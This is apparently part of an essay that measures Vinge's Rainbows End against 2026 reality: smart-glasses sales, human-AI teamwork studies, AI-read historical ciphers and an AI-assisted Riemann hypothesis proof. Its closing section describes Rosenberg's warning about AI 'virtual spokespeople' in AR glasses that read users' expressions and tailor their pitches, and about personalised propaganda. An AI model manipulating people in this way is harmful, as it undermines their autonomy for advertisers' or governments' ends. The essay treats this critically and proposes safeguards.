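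Horton enjoyed the novel in 2006 and called it a "surprisingly subtle triumph". He doubted that its future could grow out of the world of 2006, but thought it might have grown out of that of twenty years earlier. This is nearly the opposite of Vinge's claim about extrapolation. When Horton reposted the review in 2018, he added that the book had not lasted in the public imagination as well as Vinge's other novels.

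Readers who worked with computers tended to be more impressed. Lemire (2015) checked the novel's predictions on his blog ten years before its 2025 setting. He thought Vinge had done well, and pointed out that Vinge wrote the novel before the iPhone, the iPad and Android existed. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, James Pulizzi called the novel's world "eerily plausible". William Gibson had already described eyewear that displayed information in *Virtual Light* (1993), but Pulizzi thought Vinge was the first to use the idea to make databases part of the built environment.

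In 2006, MIT Technology Review asked whether Vinge would again influence the technology itself. He certainly influenced some of the people who built it. In *Are you wearing?*, an undated Microsoft blog post, an employee wrote that the novel had changed his view of what technology should do and that he loved Vinge's solution to the user interface problem. When his wife asked whether the book's view of the future was positive or negative, he found the question strangely hard to answer. In *Interview with Vernor Vinge*, Shute (2011) told Vinge that many pioneers of the augmented reality industry considered the novel a key inspiration. Neither the employee nor Shute named a product that would not exist without it.

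In April 2012, Vinge discussed Google's Glass eyewear, announced that year, in a radio interview, Boise State Public Radio's *Author Vernor Vinge Predicted Google Glasses* (2012). He was pleased and expected to be an early customer, but noted that the display in Google's video was only a strip of text across the top of the view. He hoped for a resolution of about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, which would give glasses the quality of a 100-inch television. He had mainly wondered whether consumers would accept the idea, since an invention needs both working technology and willing buyers to attract enough money. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in 2015.

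A listener asked whether the glasses were drawing people towards the Singularity. Vinge answered that anything that greatly improves people's ability to deal with their automation is a step towards humans themselves becoming superintelligent. He also thought better interfaces were at least half of any improvement in computers.

### Glasses, lenses and wristbands in late 2026

Millions of people now buy computerised glasses, but most of these glasses cannot show an overlay. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) gave figures from the research firm IDC for April to June:

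| Type | Units shipped worldwide |
|---|---|
| Audio and camera glasses without a display | 2,494,000 |
| Augmented and extended reality glasses | 505,000 |
| Virtual and mixed reality headsets | 548,000 |
| Total | 3,547,000 |

The market for smart glasses without displays has grown very quickly. Ubrani (2026), in *Smart Glasses Surge*, estimated that companies shipped about 2.25 million pairs in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024. These glasses typically have speakers, microphones and a camera, so the wearer can ask an AI assistant about whatever is in view and hear the answer. They offer some of the recall and searching that the novel's Juan does in class, but they can't show the wearer virtual castles.

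Even the half million display glasses are mostly simple ones. According to IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026), augmented reality made up only 1.9 per cent of the headsets and display glasses shipped in the second quarter, or about 20,000 units worldwide. Most of the other display glasses belong to a category IDC calls extended reality. These generally float a screen or text in front of the wearer without attaching it to anything in the room.

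The research firm Counterpoint counts a narrower group of products and finds displays even rarer. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, reported that 96 per cent of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of the year had no display. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, added that Meta made 94 per cent of the glasses without a display, and that shipments of glasses with one had grown by 449 per cent from a small base. At that rate displays could soon become common, but they would still need to be much better to match Vinge's.

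Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which went on sale in September 2025 for $799, show an image of 600 by 600 pixels to one eye. The image is about 14 degrees wide, or roughly 42 pixels per degree. Vinge's display, at 4,000 pixels across, would have 44 times as many pixels and at the same sharpness would cover about 95 degrees, enough to fill most of what a person looks at.

Other companies put a display in front of each eye. GeekRadar's *MemoMind One puts a ZEISS prescription in the same frame* (2026) described a pair with prescription lenses and two small displays, on sale from the end of November at $779 and up. Horsey's *5 Smart Glasses Tested at Augmented World Expo 2026* (2026) gave the price of Snap's augmented reality glasses as $2,195. It also described a model with a 90-degree field of view, close to what Vinge wanted, but that model has no speakers and shows the world through cameras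 instead of clear lenses.

Contact lenses are much further behind. Hi-News.ru's *Контактные линзы будущего* (2022) reported that volunteers had started wearing an augmented reality lens from the American company Mojo Vision, and that it might soon go on sale for about the price of an expensive smartphone. Mojo Vision suspended the project in January 2023 to concentrate on the tiny displays it had developed. Auganix's *Mojo Vision Receives $24.4M in Funding for AR Microdisplays* (2026) shows that governments are still paying for that work. The Dubai company Xpanceo has 28 working lens prototypes, according to Pixel Magazine's *Lentes de contacto “inteligentes” prometem chegar aos olhos em 2030* (2026). Xpanceo plans to show them in public in 2027 and to reach the market in about 2030. A separate device would supply most of the computing and power, much as Juan's clothes do for his lenses.

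Vinge's muscle-reading clothes have a closer equivalent in the wristband that Meta sells with its display glasses. It detects the electrical signals of the muscles that move the fingers, so a small pinch or swipe can control the display. Meta's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people could write 20.9 words a minute with such a band by moving their fingers as if they held a pen. This is a large advance on NASA's 2004 system, which recognised ten digits and a few words. But Louise Chumlig's 22-word reprimand to Juan would still take about a minute to write, and her pupils would have noticed her writing it.

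No city has anything like the novel's mesh of localizers. Today's best headsets find their position by mapping the room with their own cameras and depth sensors. Rosenberg (2026) says in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that the Apple Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 were the first consumer devices to make virtual objects seem part of a real room. But both are bulky, and IDC found that shipments of mixed reality headsets fell 22 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Buyers have preferred glasses that do much less but look ordinary, which supports what Vinge said in 2012 about consumer acceptance.

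Smart glasses also let people record each other without asking, as happens in the novel. Horne described a flaw in Meta's glasses that let wearers cover the warning light once recording had begun.

### Whether working with AI makes people more capable

Sales of glasses don't show that anyone thinks better with them. Vinge proposed a stricter test in 1993, when he asked whether a person and a chess program together could play better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked the same question about many kinds of work. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

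They made two comparisons, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. So the AI amplified the people, but often the person would have got an even better result by leaving the job to the AI.

How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. People who were better than the AI seem to have known when to ignore it, while weaker ones seem to have overruled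 it when it was right. Pairs also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

The AI systems in these experiments are now very old, so the averages are a poor guide to the tools of 2026. The pattern is still troubling for supporters of intelligence amplification, because as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the human partner lowered the score.

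In early 2025, the evaluation group METR tested how AI affected the work of 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 per cent, but it made the work take 19 per cent longer. Afterwards, they still believed AI had shortened it by 20 per cent.

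METR started a larger experiment that August and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error running from a 38 per cent saving to a 9 per cent loss. Newly recruited developers saved an estimated 4 per cent, with a margin that also included no benefit. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had refused to take part or had held back certain tasks rather than do them without AI. Dependence on a tool makes its effect harder to measure, since few users will agree to work without it. Pupils at Fairmont High are similarly reluctant to take their unaided exam.

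The first METR trial also shows why users' own impressions are poor evidence, which matters for a study much closer to Vinge's fiction. In *CRAFT*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant for fiction writers that they built into smart glasses. The assistant watches the writer's surroundings and suggests links to the story in progress. In their example, a novelist needs a way for her hero to pass between two worlds. When she looks at the Arc de Triomphe, the glasses suggest that it resembles an entrance, which solves her problem. She then speaks her ideas aloud, and the glasses turn the scene into an illustrated passage of fiction.

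Eight writers tried the system in 24 sessions, some of them outdoors, and produced eight stories. They thought it helped them get richer ideas from chance encounters and write in spare moments. But Cai and colleagues were exploring designs and did not compare the glasses with a notebook, so we don't know whether the stories were better than ones written with a notebook. They cite an earlier system, PANDALens, whose users wrote better travel blogs than people who recorded their trips on smartphones.

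Robert Gu would probably have got little from such glasses, because he has ideas but lacks the words for them. If an assistant supplied the words, he would wonder whose poem it was. Writers in the study had similar worries about control over their work, and Cai and colleagues made protecting that control one of their goals.

### Amateurs who read old ciphers

Two events of late 2026 show larger gains than any of these experiments, though neither had a control group. In one, amateurs used general-purpose AI models to read historical ciphers that people had failed to solve for centuries.

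Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters described the positions of French and allied troops. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reported that he gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for two different specialists.

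In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and that AI's main contribution was persistence. Historians could have solved the cipher by hand in weeks, but they had more important things to do. After several evenings on the problem, Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to check the answer. Tomokiyo said people had used AI to solve most of the list since mid-September.

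Church is much like the hobbyists in *Rainbows End*. He took up a problem that professionals had neglected, worked in his spare time and turned to a stranger on the network for help. But Tommie Parker had to find a shrub society and a group of biologists to invent his glue, while Church got nearly all his expertise from one program. Church still chose the problem and made sure someone competent checked the result.

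Vinge also anticipated how the specialists would feel. Tomokiyo was excited but had mixed feelings, because the AI had solved such difficult problems so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Xiu Xiang feels much the same at Fairmont High, but she recovers once she finds new things to make. Codebreakers may have a harder time, because the supply of centuries-old ciphers grows only when more turn up in the archives.

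The benefit to historians is clearer. At Notre-Dame in Paris, a project led by Julie Claustre trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records. Claustre said the job would take several decades by hand, and that the transcriptions let researchers ask new questions. The system reads between 88 and 94 per cent of characters correctly, so a historian who wants to rely on a particular passage still has to check the original page.

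### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work.

Alpöge had the two of them try to combine two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem. He then guided them to the right setting in the full problem, where the same tricks might work again. From there, he wrote, Claude "began to leave me in awe", and it "far outpaced me near the finish line". His favourite example is Claude's suggestion to attack a sum of length X over the powers of prime numbers with a chain of √X operations called theta lifts, an idea he thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. His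 account covers just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

The result is far beyond anything the children of Fairmont High do with their mathematical software. In 1993, Vinge suggested displays that would let a person's intuition guide a computer's search. Alpöge's intuition guided the early part of the work, but Claude later supplied most of the important ideas, reversing the roles Vinge had in mind. The chess question remains open after this one success, because nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof with a less gifted partner or on its own.

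Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean code than humans had ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate computer checks on its 175,187 files and found no errors. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that the theorem was true, though hardly any of them could explain why. Juan is in the same position when he saves Xiang's mathematics without understanding it.

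Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. If the guide succeeds, AI will have helped people understand the proof as well as find it, which is much closer to what Vinge meant by amplification than a certificate from a computer is.

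Vinge expected better interfaces to provide at least half of the progress. For Church and Alpöge, nearly all of it came from the program they used, and neither needed contact lenses or networked clothes.

### Persuasion through overlays

An assistant that can see what its owner sees is also well placed to influence him. Rosenberg, who built an early augmented reality system for the US Air Force in the 1990s, argues that AI will make overlays powerfully persuasive. This depends on whether people take the virtual objects for real ones. The Air Force research found that a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could break the illusion. Sharp pictures matter much less, because a dim room seems just as real as a bright one, but the illusion fails at once if a leg passes through a table. In Rainbows End, Zulfikar Sharif's sinking shoes similarly reveal that he is a virtual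 image.

Rosenberg expects advertisers to use two methods. A "virtual product placement" is an object that an advertiser pays to insert into someone's surroundings. A sports fan might see a passer-by wearing his team's shirt with an advertisement for a bar a few blocks ahead, while everyone else sees something different. A "virtual spokesperson" is an artificial character who talks to the customer, finds out why he is hesitating and adjusts its arguments. Rosenberg thinks conversation is the more dangerous method, for the same reason that salespeople would rather talk to a customer than hand out a brochure. He illustrates the danger with *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film about a family in a restaurant. Each of them sees a different server through their glasses, one that reads their facial expressions to sell them more.

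Rosenberg fears that governments and others could spread propaganda in the same way. Vaz plans to use You-Gotta-Believe-Me technology to show everyone the same few images, but an overlay could show each person a different message. Rosenberg presents no experiment to support the argument, and doesn't measure how much more persuasive an overlay would be than an ordinary advertisement. The shirt and the waiter are still some way off, because so few people own glasses that can show a convincing virtual object. A voice in the ear is a more immediate concern, because millions of people have already bought display-less glasses that provide one.

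He proposes that virtual products should glow or shimmer so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. Virtual spokespeople should look different from humans, announce when they are advertising and name their sponsor. These rules would deal with overlays that deceive people about what is real, but they would do less about a character who is simply very persuasive, since people can know that someone is selling to them and still buy. Vaz's nougat test, for example, worked on people who knew they were watching advertisements.
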